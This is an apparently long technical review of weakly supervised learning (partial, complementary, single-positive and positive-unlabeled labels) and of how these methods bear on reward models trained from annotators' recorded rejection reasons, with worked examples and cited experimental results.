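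Lv and colleagues prove that their approach is classifier-consistent only if the input determines the true label. This condition is reasonable when the label names the object in a photograph, such as a shoe, but less reasonable when it records why an answer was rejected, since two careful annotators may reject the same answer for different reasons.

### Ambiguity degree and the transition matrix

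The proof also requires that no wrong label always appear alongside the true one. Suppose every shortlist for a harmful output also includes rudeness. A classifier that labels all these outputs as rude always picks a label on the shortlist, so more data of the same kind won't correct it.

The ambiguity degree γ measures this risk as the highest probability that any particular wrong label appears alongside the true one. If γ is 0.9, any given wrong label is absent from the shortlist at least 10 percent of the time. If γ is 1, some wrong label may appear on every shortlist that contains the true one. Under the uniform model with four reasons, γ is only 3/7, because three of the seven shortlists that contain harm also contain rudeness.

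A high ambiguity degree is realistic when two reasons are easily confused. Lv and colleagues tested this case by adding only labels similar to the true one, with probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9. Progressive identification lost less accuracy than the comparison methods.

The truth can sometimes be recovered even when γ = 1. In *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*, Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama (2021) compare the ambiguity condition with the condition that the transition matrix be invertible. The matrix has a column for each true label and a row for each possible record, and each entry is the probability of that record given that label. If the matrix is invertible, we can calculate the shares of the true labels from the shares of the records.

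Their example has two classes. An item of class 1 comes with the shortlist {1} with probability r and {1, 2} otherwise, while an item of class 2 always comes with {1, 2}. The ambiguity degree is 1, because label 1 appears in the shortlist of every class 2 item. A method that only looks for labels consistent with the shortlists can fail completely, because a classifier that always answers "class 1" is consistent with every shortlist.

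The matrix is nevertheless invertible. If r = 0.5 and 30 percent of the records are {1}, then 60 percent of the examples belong to class 1. But the analyst has to know r, because with r = 0.75 the same records would imply 40 percent. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) gives an even simpler case, in which class 1 is always recorded as {1}. Each record then reveals the class, although the ambiguity degree is still 1.

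The reverse can also happen. Yoshida and colleagues construct a matrix for four classes, shown here with the four reasons as labels.

| Shortlist | Harm decisive | Falsehood decisive | Rudeness decisive | Irrelevance decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or rudeness | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harm or irrelevance | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Falsehood or rudeness | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falsehood or irrelevance | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

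The ambiguity degree is only 0.5. But if half the annotators reject an output mainly for harm and half mainly for falsehood, all four shortlists are equally common. The same is true if they are split evenly between rudeness and irrelevance, so the records can't be used to tell the two situations apart. If all annotators agree on the decisive reason, the problem disappears, because only one reason fits both of the shortlists they produce. An ambiguity degree below 1 guarantees an invertible matrix when there are two or three classes, as Yoshida and colleagues prove, but not when there are four or more.

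Transition matrices also explain the earlier example with two worlds, if "only harmful", "only false" and "both" are treated as three classes. Under the severity rule, "only harmful" and "both" are each recorded as "harm", so their columns are identical and the matrix is not invertible. Adding the log from reviewers who choose at random makes the columns different and the combined matrix invertible. Yoshida and colleagues point out that their theory covers such combinations of data sources.

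### Learning from excluded reasons

Annotators who can't name the decisive reason may still be able to rule out a reason that wasn't. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, show how to train a classifier on these exclusions alone. They assume that every reason except the decisive one is equally likely to be excluded. A developer can meet this assumption by having software pick one reason at random, asking the annotator whether it was decisive, and keeping the cases where the answer is no.

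The correction takes a few lines to derive. Let pₖ be the probability that reason k was decisive and eₖ the probability that the record excludes it. A record can exclude k only if k was not decisive, which has a probability of 1 − pₖ, and it then names k in one case out of K − 1. Therefore

eₖ = (1 − pₖ) / (K − 1), which gives pₖ = 1 − (K − 1) × eₖ.

Now let Lₖ be the classifier's loss if k is the true label. With true labels, the expected loss would be the sum of pₖ × Lₖ over all reasons. Substituting for pₖ gives

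sum of pₖLₖ = sum of Lₖ − (K − 1) × (sum of eₖLₖ).

The right-hand side contains only the exclusion probabilities, which the data provide. For a single example, the corrected loss is therefore

−(K − 1) × (loss for the excluded reason) + (sum of the losses for all K reasons).

Suppose four reasons have losses of 0.1, 1, 2 and 3, and the first was decisive. The losses add up to 6.1.

| Excluded reason | Corrected loss |
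|---|---|
| 2 | −3 × 1 + 6.1 = 3.1 |
| 3 | −3 × 2 + 6.1 = 0.1 |
| 4 | −3 × 3 + 6.1 = −2.9 |
| Average | 0.1 |

The average equals the loss for the true reason, although the records don't show which reason that is. Unlike the weights for shortlists, the correction doesn't require an estimate of the true probabilities. It also works with any loss function, whereas an earlier version from 2017 couldn't be used with cross-entropy.

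A correction can exist even when exclusions aren't uniform. Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, state the general form, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix. Under uniform exclusions, this gives the formula above. For any other rule, the developer has to know the matrix, and Ishida and colleagues consider estimating it "fairly difficult without strong assumptions".

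### Negative losses and overfitting

The average in the table covers all three possible exclusions, but a training set usually contains only one per example. If that one is reason 4, the corrected loss is

0.1 + 1 + 2 − 2 × L₄.

The classifier can reduce this loss without limit by driving the probability of reason 4 towards zero, which makes L₄ grow indefinitely. At L₄ = 10 the corrected loss is −16.9. The other two exclusions would then have losses of 10.1 and 7.1, and the average of all three would still be 0.1, but training never uses those two values. Rejecting reason 4 is right for this example, but because the loss keeps falling as certainty increases, a flexible network can reduce it more by memorizing which reason each record excludes than by learning what distinguishes the classes.

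Ishida and colleagues observed this on images of handwritten digits. With a linear model, the average corrected loss on the training data fell below zero after about 100 passes. Accuracy on new images peaked at about the same time and then declined. With a more flexible network, the loss became negative much sooner, and accuracy dropped sharply afterwards.

Two proposed remedies divide the total loss into one part per class, none of which could be negative with true labels. One remedy replaces negative parts with zero. The other reverses the training step when a part becomes negative, to undo some of the overfitting, and it worked better with flexible networks. A developer can still use the original formula to compare trained classifiers on new exclusions and choose among them without true labels.

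To find the cause of the overfitting, Chou and colleagues compared ordinary training, in which each example keeps one excluded label throughout, with a version that drew a new one for every pass. The loss became persistently negative only with the fixed labels. Both versions used the same formula, so the overfitting comes from using it with one fixed excluded label per example.

They also measured how well the corrected loss directs training. The gradient, which determines how each step changes the classifier, is right on average over all possible exclusions. With one exclusion per example it usually points far from the right direction. On CIFAR-10, its mean squared error was about 0.05, compared with 0.0002 for a simpler loss:

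−log(1 − predicted probability of the excluded label).

This loss is never negative. Its gradient is slightly biased but varies far less from one exclusion to the next. The table compares the resulting accuracy on new images.

| Training loss | Kuzushiji-MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, large network |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased correction | 54% | 29% |
| Negative parts set to zero | 57% | 34% |
| Reversed steps for negative parts | 66% | 41% |
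| Simpler loss | 76% | 54% |

The simpler loss is the classifier-consistent loss for a shortlist of every label except the excluded one. Under uniform exclusions, it leads to the right classifier with enough data, though it can't estimate that classifier's true average loss. Whether a method has an unbiased estimate of the loss is therefore a poor guide to whether it will train the better classifier. These accuracies are also low in absolute terms, because excluding one of ten classes provides very little information.

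Yoshida and colleagues keep the unbiased correction and add a penalty on large raw scores, the numbers that the classifier converts into probabilities. If the penalty grows fast enough, the loss has a lower limit, and minimizing it still yields the true probabilities. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the method beat the alternatives over a hundredfold range of penalty strengths.

Another solution is to collect more exclusions. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2020) generalizes the correction to s excluded labels. The corrected loss adds up the losses for the remaining labels and subtracts (K − 1 − s) / s times the loss for each excluded one. With four reasons, this factor is 2 for one exclusion, 0.5 for two and zero for three, when only the decisive reason is left. Each additional exclusion weakens the subtracted term, which causes the overfitting.

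Processing the exclusions together is better than splitting them into separate examples. If an annotator excludes seven of ten reasons, the full set of exclusions leaves three candidates, while each exclusion on its own leaves nine.

### One condition for both formats

Any set of exclusions is also a shortlist of the reasons that remain. Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, use this to bring both formats under one condition. They call partial labels proper if

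p(shortlist | output, decisive reason) = C(output, shortlist)

for every shortlist that contains the decisive reason, and zero for all others. The function C can depend on the output and on the shortlist, but not on which of the candidates was decisive. For uniform shortlists C is 1 / (2^(K−1) − 1), and for uniform exclusions it is 1 / (K − 1).

If the condition holds, the analyst doesn't need to know C. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i was decisive is C × pᵢ divided by the sum of C × pⱼ over the shortlist. C cancels, leaving the weight wᵢ from before. The weights therefore stay valid even if, for example, annotators write longer shortlists for long medical answers than for short jokes. This considerably strengthens the case for correction, which no longer depends on knowing the recording rule in full.

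Properness doesn't guarantee that the shortlists contain enough information, though. Suppose annotators write "harm or falsehood" whenever either was decisive, and "rudeness or irrelevance" whenever either of those was. The properness condition holds with C = 1, but no amount of data can separate harm from falsehood. The weights would be correct if we knew the true probabilities, but these records don't determine them. A method that relies on properness therefore also needs a condition such as a low ambiguity degree or an invertible transition matrix.

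### Reasons chosen by people

The experiments above mostly used shortlists and exclusions that software had generated from known labels. Annotators explaining a judgment are likely to mention whatever stands out, and some moderation policies require this. YouTube's reviewers, for instance, choose the most obvious of several severe violations.

Suppose annotators add harm to the shortlist in 80 percent of the cases where falsehood was decisive, because possible harm is easy to imagine, but add falsehood in only 20 percent of the cases where harm was decisive. If the two reasons are equally common and no others appear, falsehood was decisive in 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80 percent of the cases with the shortlist "harm or falsehood". The standard weights would be 50 percent for each reason. Properness fails because the probability of the shortlist depends on which reason was decisive.

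Salience also distorts the correction for exclusions. In the example with losses of 0.1, 1, 2 and 3, imagine that annotators usually rule out the most obviously wrong reason. They exclude reason 4 in 80 percent of cases and reasons 2 and 3 in 10 percent each. The average corrected loss is then

0.1 × 3.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−2.9) = −2.0,

instead of 0.1.

A developer who knows these rates can correct for them. They could be estimated by asking some annotators for both a shortlist and the decisive reason, and a modest sample might be enough if the rates are stable. Asking random yes/no questions avoids the problem because software chooses the candidates, but annotators still have to know their own decisive reason.

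Wen, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraged Weighted Loss for Partial Label Learning*, relax the uniform assumption by giving each wrong label its own probability of joining the shortlist. In their example, an annotator labelling a photograph of a dog is more likely to add "cat" than "truck". They still assume that labels join the shortlist independently. That may be unrealistic when the labels are reasons, because an annotator who has already listed harm may feel less need to add rudeness.

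The rates probably also vary with the output. An annotator can easily miss a wrong drug dose in a fluent answer, but may notice the same error in a clumsy one. Recent work on images addresses this kind of dependence. *Tuning the Right Foundation Models is What you Need* (2025) notes that annotators tend to choose candidates related in meaning to the true label, and uses a small neural network to simulate shortlists tailored to each image. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025) provides a benchmark with shortlists from human annotators, which is a better test than simulated shortlists.

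Better training methods for this situation exist, but their guarantees are still limited. *Mitigating Instance Entanglement in Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (2026) proposes a loss that adjusts the classifier's confidence in both candidates and non-candidates. The consistency analysis it cites for this family of losses depends on specific assumptions about how the shortlists arise. In their 2025 paper on inexact supervision, Wang and colleagues describe consistent methods for such cases as very challenging, because a labeling process that changes from example to example is hard to estimate. Properness permits some dependence on the output, but not the kind in the drug example, where the output affects which true reasons annotators overlook.

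Even a perfect classifier of decisive reasons would predict only why an annotator rejected an output. It would not be a reward model, because it would not predict how bad the output was or how much better it would be without the fault. A developer would still need comparisons or ratings to set the size of the reward, and could use the predicted reasons to check what influences it.

The assumption that only one label is true causes the most trouble. If the annotator's shortlist for the aspirin answer is "harm or falsehood", both labels describe real faults, but their weights must add up to 1, so any evidence for harm counts as evidence against falsehood. The method is still valid for predicting the decisive reason, but a developer who reads its output as a list of faults will underestimate the fault that was not decisive.

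We could restore the assumption by treating each combination of faults as a separate class. Four criteria give 15 possible combinations for a rejected output, and ten give 1,023. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a transition matrix can be inverted only if there are at least as many kinds of record as true classes. With four criteria, a log that records one reason per rejection has only four kinds of record for 15 classes, so inverting the matrix cannot recover the combinations, even if the developer knows the recording rule exactly.

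## Several reasons true, one recorded: bias and correction

A developer can train a model to answer a separate yes/no question for each criterion. Ten criteria need ten outputs this way, compared with 1,023 classes if every combination of faults gets its own class. When the log stores only one true reason per rejection, training such a model is single-positive multi-label learning, the setting Cole and colleagues studied. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the same research as it relates to toxic text.

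### The assume-negative loss

With complete labels, the usual loss adds −log p for each label that applies to an image and −log(1 − p) for each label that doesn't, where p is the label's predicted probability. Single-positive data supply only the −log p term for the one recorded label. A model trained on that term alone could bring its loss to zero by predicting every label for every image. The assume-negative loss prevents this by adding −log(1 − p) for every unrecorded label.

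The assumption that unrecorded labels are absent is nearly always right. COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, has 80 possible labels and an average of 2.9 true ones per image. If only one true label is recorded per image, an average of 1.9 of the 79 unrecorded labels are false negatives, so about 98 percent of the assumed absences are correct. But training then treats about two thirds of the true labels as absent.

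Cole and colleagues measured the damage with mean average precision, which ranks the test images by their score for each label and measures how consistently the images with that label come first. A perfect ranking scores 100. On COCO, a network trained on full labels reached 75.8, and one trained with the assume-negative loss reached 64.1. A third network, trained on one positive label per image and all the true negatives but no false ones, reached 70.5. Slightly more than half of the drop therefore came from the false negatives, and the rest came from having fewer positives.

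Li, Wang and Chen (2023) point out in *Pushing One Pair of Labels Apart Each Time in Multi-Label Learning* that the assumed negatives, correct and incorrect together, also far outnumber the recorded label and dominate training. If all 80 raw scores are zero, the usual loss moves each label's score with a force of 0.5, so the total force is 39.5 for the 79 assumed negatives and 0.5 for the recorded positive. Li and colleagues propose a loss that mainly separates the recorded label from the highest-scoring unrecorded one, which reduces the total force on the unrecorded labels in the same situation to about 1. The highest-scoring unrecorded label may well be true, so this loss slows the damage but doesn't prevent it.

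### Four repairs

Cole and colleagues tried four ways of weakening the assumption that unrecorded labels are negative. The simplest multiplies the loss for each unrecorded label by 1/79 on COCO, so that all the negatives together count as much as the one recorded positive. Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, so the model gains less from being certain that a label is absent.

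Another repair stops assuming that missing labels are negative and adds a penalty when the average number of labels predicted per image strays from an expected number, such as 2.9. The penalty rules out predicting every label, but it doesn't identify which labels are missing. Online label estimation adds an estimate of each missing label and updates it alongside the classifier during training. Cole and colleagues suggest that networks learn correct labels more easily than arbitrary ones, so the estimates should move towards the correct labels.

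The table shows mean average precision when only the last layer of the network was trained.

| | Pascal VOC | COCO | NUS-WIDE | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 20 | 80 | 81 | 312 |
| True labels per image | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 31.4 |
| Full labels | 86.7 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 29.1 |
| Assume negative | 84.2 | 62.3 | 46.2 | 17.2 |
| Weaker negatives | 84.1 | 63.1 | 45.8 | 17.9 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 64.8 | 48.5 | 15.4 |
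| Expected number of labels | 83.8 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 18.0 |
| Online label estimation | 86.5 | 66.3 | 49.5 | 16.2 |

With an average of 1.5 true labels per image, online estimation scores within 0.2 points of full labels. On CUB, where the labels are bird attributes and the average image has 31, every method loses more than a third of the score. If reward data behave similarly, the number of faults in a typical bad response will matter more than the number of criteria on the form.

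Cole and colleagues got these results by tuning every method on a fully labelled fifth of the training images. A developer whose log records only one reason would have to collect such a set first. Estimating the expected number of labels requires fewer fully labelled images. In their tests on two datasets, an estimate from five such images would probably have worked about as well as the true average.

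*One Positive Label is Sufficient* offers a stronger guarantee, an unbiased estimate of the loss that full labels would give. But the formula contains the probability of each label given the image, which is what the classifier has to learn. The method estimates these probabilities from the recorded labels and from similar images, so the guarantee holds only if the estimates are right. Its derivation also equates the chance that a label is recorded with the chance that it is true. If a response is harmful with probability 0.9 and false with probability 0.9, the chances of recording each reason would add up to 1.8, but they can't exceed 1 when only one reason is recorded. Other methods assume that all labels are equally common. *Can Class-Priors Help Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning?* replaces that assumption with estimated frequencies.

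### When annotators record the most prominent label

To simulate single-positive data, Cole and colleagues kept one true label per image at random, though they acknowledge that real annotators may prefer familiar or large objects. *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Arroyo, Perona and Cole, 2023) compared random choice on COCO with three more realistic rules. When larger objects were more likely to supply the label, average precision across four training methods fell by 7.3 points. Favouring objects near the centre lowered it by only 1.4 points. The most accurate method under random choice treats unrecorded labels as unknown, and its average precision fell from 70.7 to 61.2 under the size rule. The ranking of the methods changed little, so the random benchmark is a reasonable guide to which method to use but overstates how well it will work.

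A severity policy is stricter than these rules because it always keeps the top reason, while they only favour it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of such a policy in *Seeing Beyond the Obvious*, keeping only the most prominent label of each image. They defined prominence in three ways, one of which uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

| Label kept for each COCO image | Unrecorded labels treated as absent | Best method tested | Full labels |
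|---|---|---|---|
| Highest classifier confidence | 56.3 | 69.8 | 79.2 |
| Largest area | 46.1 | 58.4 | 79.2 |
| Best match according to CLIP | 62.7 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

Under the area rule, even the best method scores more than 20 points below training on full labels. *One Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which introduced this version of the problem, explains that the missing labels tend to belong to less noticeable objects, which are harder to recognize. For example, a handbag is rarely the largest object in a photograph of someone carrying it. Jin and colleagues found that the network's internal representations of recorded and unrecorded handbags differ noticeably, so a classifier that learns from the prominent, recorded handbags may miss the unrecorded ones.

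The remedy builds a second model of each category from unrecorded examples that both the classifier and CLIP score as likely. Only 17 percent of the added labels were correct, compared with 1.5 percent for random guesses, but using them cautiously still raised precision on COCO by 1.2 points under the confidence rule. These methods improve results by finding unrecorded labels that resemble recorded ones. For a reward model, this again works only if false claims look alike in harmful and harmless responses.

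### Reward heads under a harm-first rule

A small calculation shows what assume-negative training can do to a reward model. It is a constructed illustration, not a published result.

Suppose the reward model has one output, or head, for harm and one for falsehood, and subtracts their sum from the reward. Let H be the probability that an annotator finds a given response harmful, and F the probability that they find it false. For now, assume the two judgments are independent given the response. Annotators record harm whenever they find it, and falsehood only if they find no harm.

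If a reason appears in a share q of the records for such a response, the expected loss for its head is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. Each head therefore learns how often annotators record its reason. For harm this is H, the right answer. For falsehood it is F × (1 − H), because annotators record falsehood only when they find the response false and not harmful.

| | Response A | Response B |
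|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, H | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of falsehood, F | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Falsehood head under harm first | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Falsehood head if annotators choose a true reason at random | 0.495 | 0.475 |

Response A is far more likely to be false than B, but the falsehood head scores A only a fifth as high as B. More data only brings its scores closer to these wrong values.

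If annotators instead pick one reason at random whenever both apply, falsehood goes unrecorded in only half of those cases, and the falsehood head learns F × (1 − H/2). The order is then correct, but a true gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.02, which could easily be lost in a trained model's noise.

Suppose the language model learns to write a version of A that makes the same false claims but is much less harmful, so that H falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

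| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True penalty, H + F | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Harm head | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Falsehood head | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Learned penalty | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The penalty should fall by 0.8 but falls by only 0.08. When the response contains less harm, annotators start to record the falsehood that was already there, and the rise in the falsehood head's output cancels nine tenths of the improvement. Training may therefore not make the change if its KL penalty exceeds 0.08, even though the true improvement is 0.8.

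The reason lies in the sum of the two heads:

H + F × (1 − H) = 1 − (1 − H) × (1 − F).

This is the probability that an annotator finds at least one fault and rejects the response. The model predicts verdicts perfectly, so a test of its accept/reject predictions would reveal no problem. But its scores don't distinguish one fault from two. Annotators would almost certainly reject A for falsehood anyway, so removing the harm hardly changes A's score. If the language model then also reduces F to 0.1, the learned penalty drops from 0.91 to 0.19, so almost all the reward comes from removing the last fault.

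Choosing the recorded reason at random doesn't help. If annotators record exactly one reason per rejection, the heads' outputs add up to the probability of rejection however that reason is chosen, and the penalty for A still falls from 0.99 to 0.91.

Giving the heads different weights can make the bias worse. Suppose the developer cares about falsehood twice as much as harm and doubles the falsehood score. Under the harm-first rule, the learned penalty for A then rises from 0.9 + 2 × 0.09 = 1.08 before the change to 0.1 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.72 after it, so the reward model penalizes the language model for becoming less harmful.

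### Correcting the falsehood score

If the developer knows the rule, the same algebra suggests a correction. Annotators can record falsehood only when they find no harm, so we divide by the probability of that:

F = P(falsehood recorded) / (1 − P(harm recorded)).

This gives the correct values for both A (0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9) and B (0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5). The summed penalty for A is then 1.8 before the change and 1.0 after.

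Developers can build the correction into training by leaving out the falsehood term whenever harm is the recorded reason. The falsehood head then learns only from cases where annotators would have recorded falsehood if they had found it, and its score can't exceed 1. With a longer severity ranking, the denominator for each reason is 1 minus the total probability of the more severe ones. Reasons low in the ranking will have few usable records. If rudeness ranked below harm and falsehood, only 1 percent of the records for A would provide information about rudeness.

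The ratio always gives the probability that an annotator who finds no harm finds the response false. It equals F only if annotators who do find harm are equally likely to find the response false, and often they aren't. A wrong drug dose is harmful because it is false, so everyone who notices the harm also notices the falsehood. If A is such a response, F is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. Instructions for making a weapon may be harmful only if they are accurate. If A is that kind of response, nobody who finds it harmful also finds it false, and F is 0.09. The correction gives 0.9 in both cases because the records are the same.

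Without independence, the records still provide bounds:

P(falsehood recorded) ≤ F ≤ P(falsehood recorded) + P(harm recorded).

These are the bounds from the two-worlds example, applied to a single response. For A they are 0.09 and 0.99, and for B they are 0.45 and 0.55, so we can't tell which of the two is more likely to be false. The gap between the bounds equals the probability that the response is harmful. We can therefore use the log to closely estimate the probability of falsehood only for responses that are almost never harmful.

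**Certain harm.** If every annotator finds a response harmful, nobody records falsehood for it. The formula becomes 0 / 0, and the bounds run from 0 to 1. When harm is nearly certain, small errors in the heads can cause large errors in the corrected score. With H = 0.99 and F = 0.9, the falsehood head should learn 0.009. If the harm head outputs 0.985 rather than 0.99, the corrected score is 0.009 / 0.015 = 0.6 instead of the true 0.9.

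These two problems limit the correction in different cases. Independence given the response is easiest to defend when all careful annotators would agree, from the text, on whether the response is harmful and whether it is false. H is then either 0 or 1, so independence holds trivially, but annotators never record falsehood for any harmful response. When annotators disagree about harm, the log contains information about falsehood, but whatever makes them disagree may affect both judgments. Stricter annotators, for example, may find more of both faults. The correction is most useful for borderline responses whose two possible faults are largely unrelated.

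### Positive-unlabeled learning

Learning to detect falsehood from this feedback is also a case of positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier on known positive examples and unlabeled ones that may be positive or negative. The known positives are the responses logged as false. The responses logged as harmful are unlabeled for falsehood, because any of them could also be false.

The method doesn't need any confirmed negatives. In the form used by Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, it scores every example as if it were negative and calculates

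(1 − η) × (loss on negatives) = (loss on all examples) − η × (loss on positives),

where η is the share of positives and each loss is an average. Suppose 25 percent of responses are false, and treating responses as true gives an average loss of 0.8 overall and 2.0 on the known false ones. The true responses then contribute 0.8 − 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.3 to the total, even though nobody has identified them. As with complementary labels, a flexible network can drive this estimate below zero by memorizing the data, and the standard remedy is to limit how far it can fall.

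The calculation works only if the known positives are typical of all positives. The usual assumption, "selected completely at random", is that every positive has the same chance c of being recorded. The falsehood head then learns c × F. With c = 0.5, it scores A at 0.45 and B at 0.25. Both scores are too low but in the right order, and dividing by c corrects them.

Under the harm-first rule, the chance that a false response is recorded as false is 1 − H, or 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Choosing at random among the true reasons also violates the assumption, because a falsehood is always recorded when it is the only fault but only half the time when the response is also harmful. Software could satisfy the assumption by picking the criterion at random before the annotator sees the response.

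Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2024) apply the same assumption to exclusions in *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*. For each class, every example outside it has the same chance of receiving the complementary label "not this class". The chance may differ between classes, so software could ask about rudeness more often than about harm. If 20 percent of rejections are mainly for rudeness and 40 percent of all rejections carry the label "not for rudeness", the chance is 40 out of 80, or 50 percent. Earlier consistent methods required either uniform exclusions or a set of ordinary labels to estimate the transition matrix from. The new method requires only the overall share of each class, which developers can estimate from the same data under a further assumption. It still allows only one true class per example.

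### Unlabeled behaviour in reward learning

Xu and Denil applied positive-unlabeled learning to reward models for robots. In a common form of imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and its output serves as the reward. At first the robot fails, so treating its attempts as negative does little harm. As the robot improves, some attempts succeed, and the classifier can distinguish these from the demonstrations only by irrelevant features such as lighting. Xu and Denil therefore treat the attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures.

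They use the same method to detect when a reward model is unreliable. States with human reward labels are the positive examples because developers can check the model's accuracy on them. The robot's other experience is unlabeled. If the classifier marks a state as unreliable, the system sets its reward to zero, so the robot has less to gain from exploiting the reward model's errors.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, tested the approach on stored data from simulated robot arms. The positive-unlabeled correction improved results on three of the four tasks. It raised the average return from 173 to 214 on a sliding task and from 232 to 257 on a stacking task. A system with access to the true rewards averaged 312 and 300 on those tasks, respectively.

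For language models, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as whether a user copies an answer. Users copy an answer only if they like it and also feel a need to copy it, so

P(copied) = P(liked) × P(user acts).

The chance that a user acts on an answer they like varies widely. People may copy a useful factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. The method trains one model to estimate the chance that the user likes an answer and another to estimate the chance that they act on it if they do, then uses both to interpret missing signals. If these estimates are 0.8 and 0.3, an uncopied answer still has a 0.8 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.24) = 74 percent chance of being liked.

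They tested this on existing datasets by hiding some of the positive labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains harmfulness ratings, a reward model that treated missing signals as negative explained 55 percent of the variation in the true labels. The new method explained 79 percent, but only 65 percent when it could not learn how the chance of acting varied.

The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of both factors are correct, and the copying data alone can't guarantee this. If users copy an answer 9 percent of the time, that could mean that 90 percent like it and a tenth of those copy it, or that 10 percent like it and nine tenths of those copy it. The log doesn't show how often satisfied users do nothing. In a harm-first log, the rate of falsehood entries is also a product, F × (1 − H), but the harm entries give H. If the faults are independent, a developer can therefore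 calculate how often the rule leaves a falsehood unrecorded.

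## The view that overall preferences already contain the criteria

All these corrections try to recover the separate criteria, but a developer who only wants a reward model that ranks responses as annotators do may not need those criteria. An overall choice already reflects how the annotator weighed harm against usefulness, and it is cheap to collect. Some researchers go further and try to extract the criteria from large sets of choices. Because harm decides some pairs and accuracy or tone decides others, the dataset as a whole may contain information about the criteria that individual labels don't.

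### Recovering the weights

Suppose every response has a known score on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B are then

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K,

where dₖ is the difference between the two responses on criterion k and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Say that harm costs a response 2 points and falsehood costs it 1. Annotators will choose a harmless response over a harmful but otherwise identical one 88 percent of the time, and a true response over a false one 73 percent of the time. No label mentions a criterion, yet the two percentages reveal both weights.

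Overall preferences don't reveal the weight of each criterion if the criteria always vary together. If every harmful response in the data is also false, and every harmless one is true, the choices reveal a combined penalty of 3 but not whether harm and falsehood contribute 2 and 1 or 0 and 3. The differences between paired responses have to span the space of criteria, so that no nonzero weighting of the criteria scores both responses equally in every pair. Cherukuri and Lala (2025) prove in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* that a linear Bradley–Terry fit then approaches the true weights. Doubling the number of criteria requires about twice as many comparisons, and halving the error requires four times as many.

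A dataset of overall preferences can determine the weight of every criterion even if each choice depends on only one. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves that the weights are identifiable if and only if the differences on the criteria that counted in each pair together span the space of criteria. But the theorem assumes that the analyst knows which criteria counted in each pair. If annotators often overlook falsehoods and the analyst assumes they noticed, the fitted weight for falsehood will be too low.

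As in Xing's attention model, the choices also don't determine the overall scale of the weights, because larger weights affect choices in the same way as more reliable annotators. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) removes this ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to 1, which doesn't change their ratio.

Sharing weights across prompts can also remove the need for comparisons between prompts. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so nothing links the scores of medical answers to those of film reviews. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that a model with a separate score for every answer needs such links. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that a linear model does not, because it uses the same weights for all answers. This assumes that harm counts as much in one kind of answer as in another.

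None of this contradicts the rotation theorem of Drago and colleagues, who had to learn the objectives. In the linear model, by contrast, someone has already scored every response on every criterion, and only the weights are unknown. The scores have to come from a source other than the choices, and methods for extracting criteria differ mainly in which source they use.

### Principal components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, take the scores from a language model's internal representation of each response. Their Decomposed Reward Models work as follows:

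1. Feed the chosen and the rejected response of each pair into a model and record the embedding of each, a list of 2,048 numbers for the smallest model tested.
2. Subtract the rejected embedding from the chosen one to get a difference vector z. Luo and colleagues did this for 550,000 pairs.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these vectors. It finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
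4. Treat each direction as a separate reward head, which scores a response by how far its embedding extends in that direction.
5. For a new user or attribute, measure each head's loss on a few labelled comparisons, and weight the heads in proportion to exp(−loss).

The table shows accuracy on five attributes, including humour and scientific rigour, with five labelled comparisons per attribute and 100 heads. Where Luo and colleagues tried two kinds of random heads, the table gives the better result.

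| Source of the embeddings | One trained head | Random heads | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B language model | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

The components do better than random directions in all three cases. With the smallest model, however, random directions achieve almost three quarters of the components' improvement over a single head, so much of the benefit for that model comes from fitting a combination of heads to the labelled examples, whatever the heads measure.

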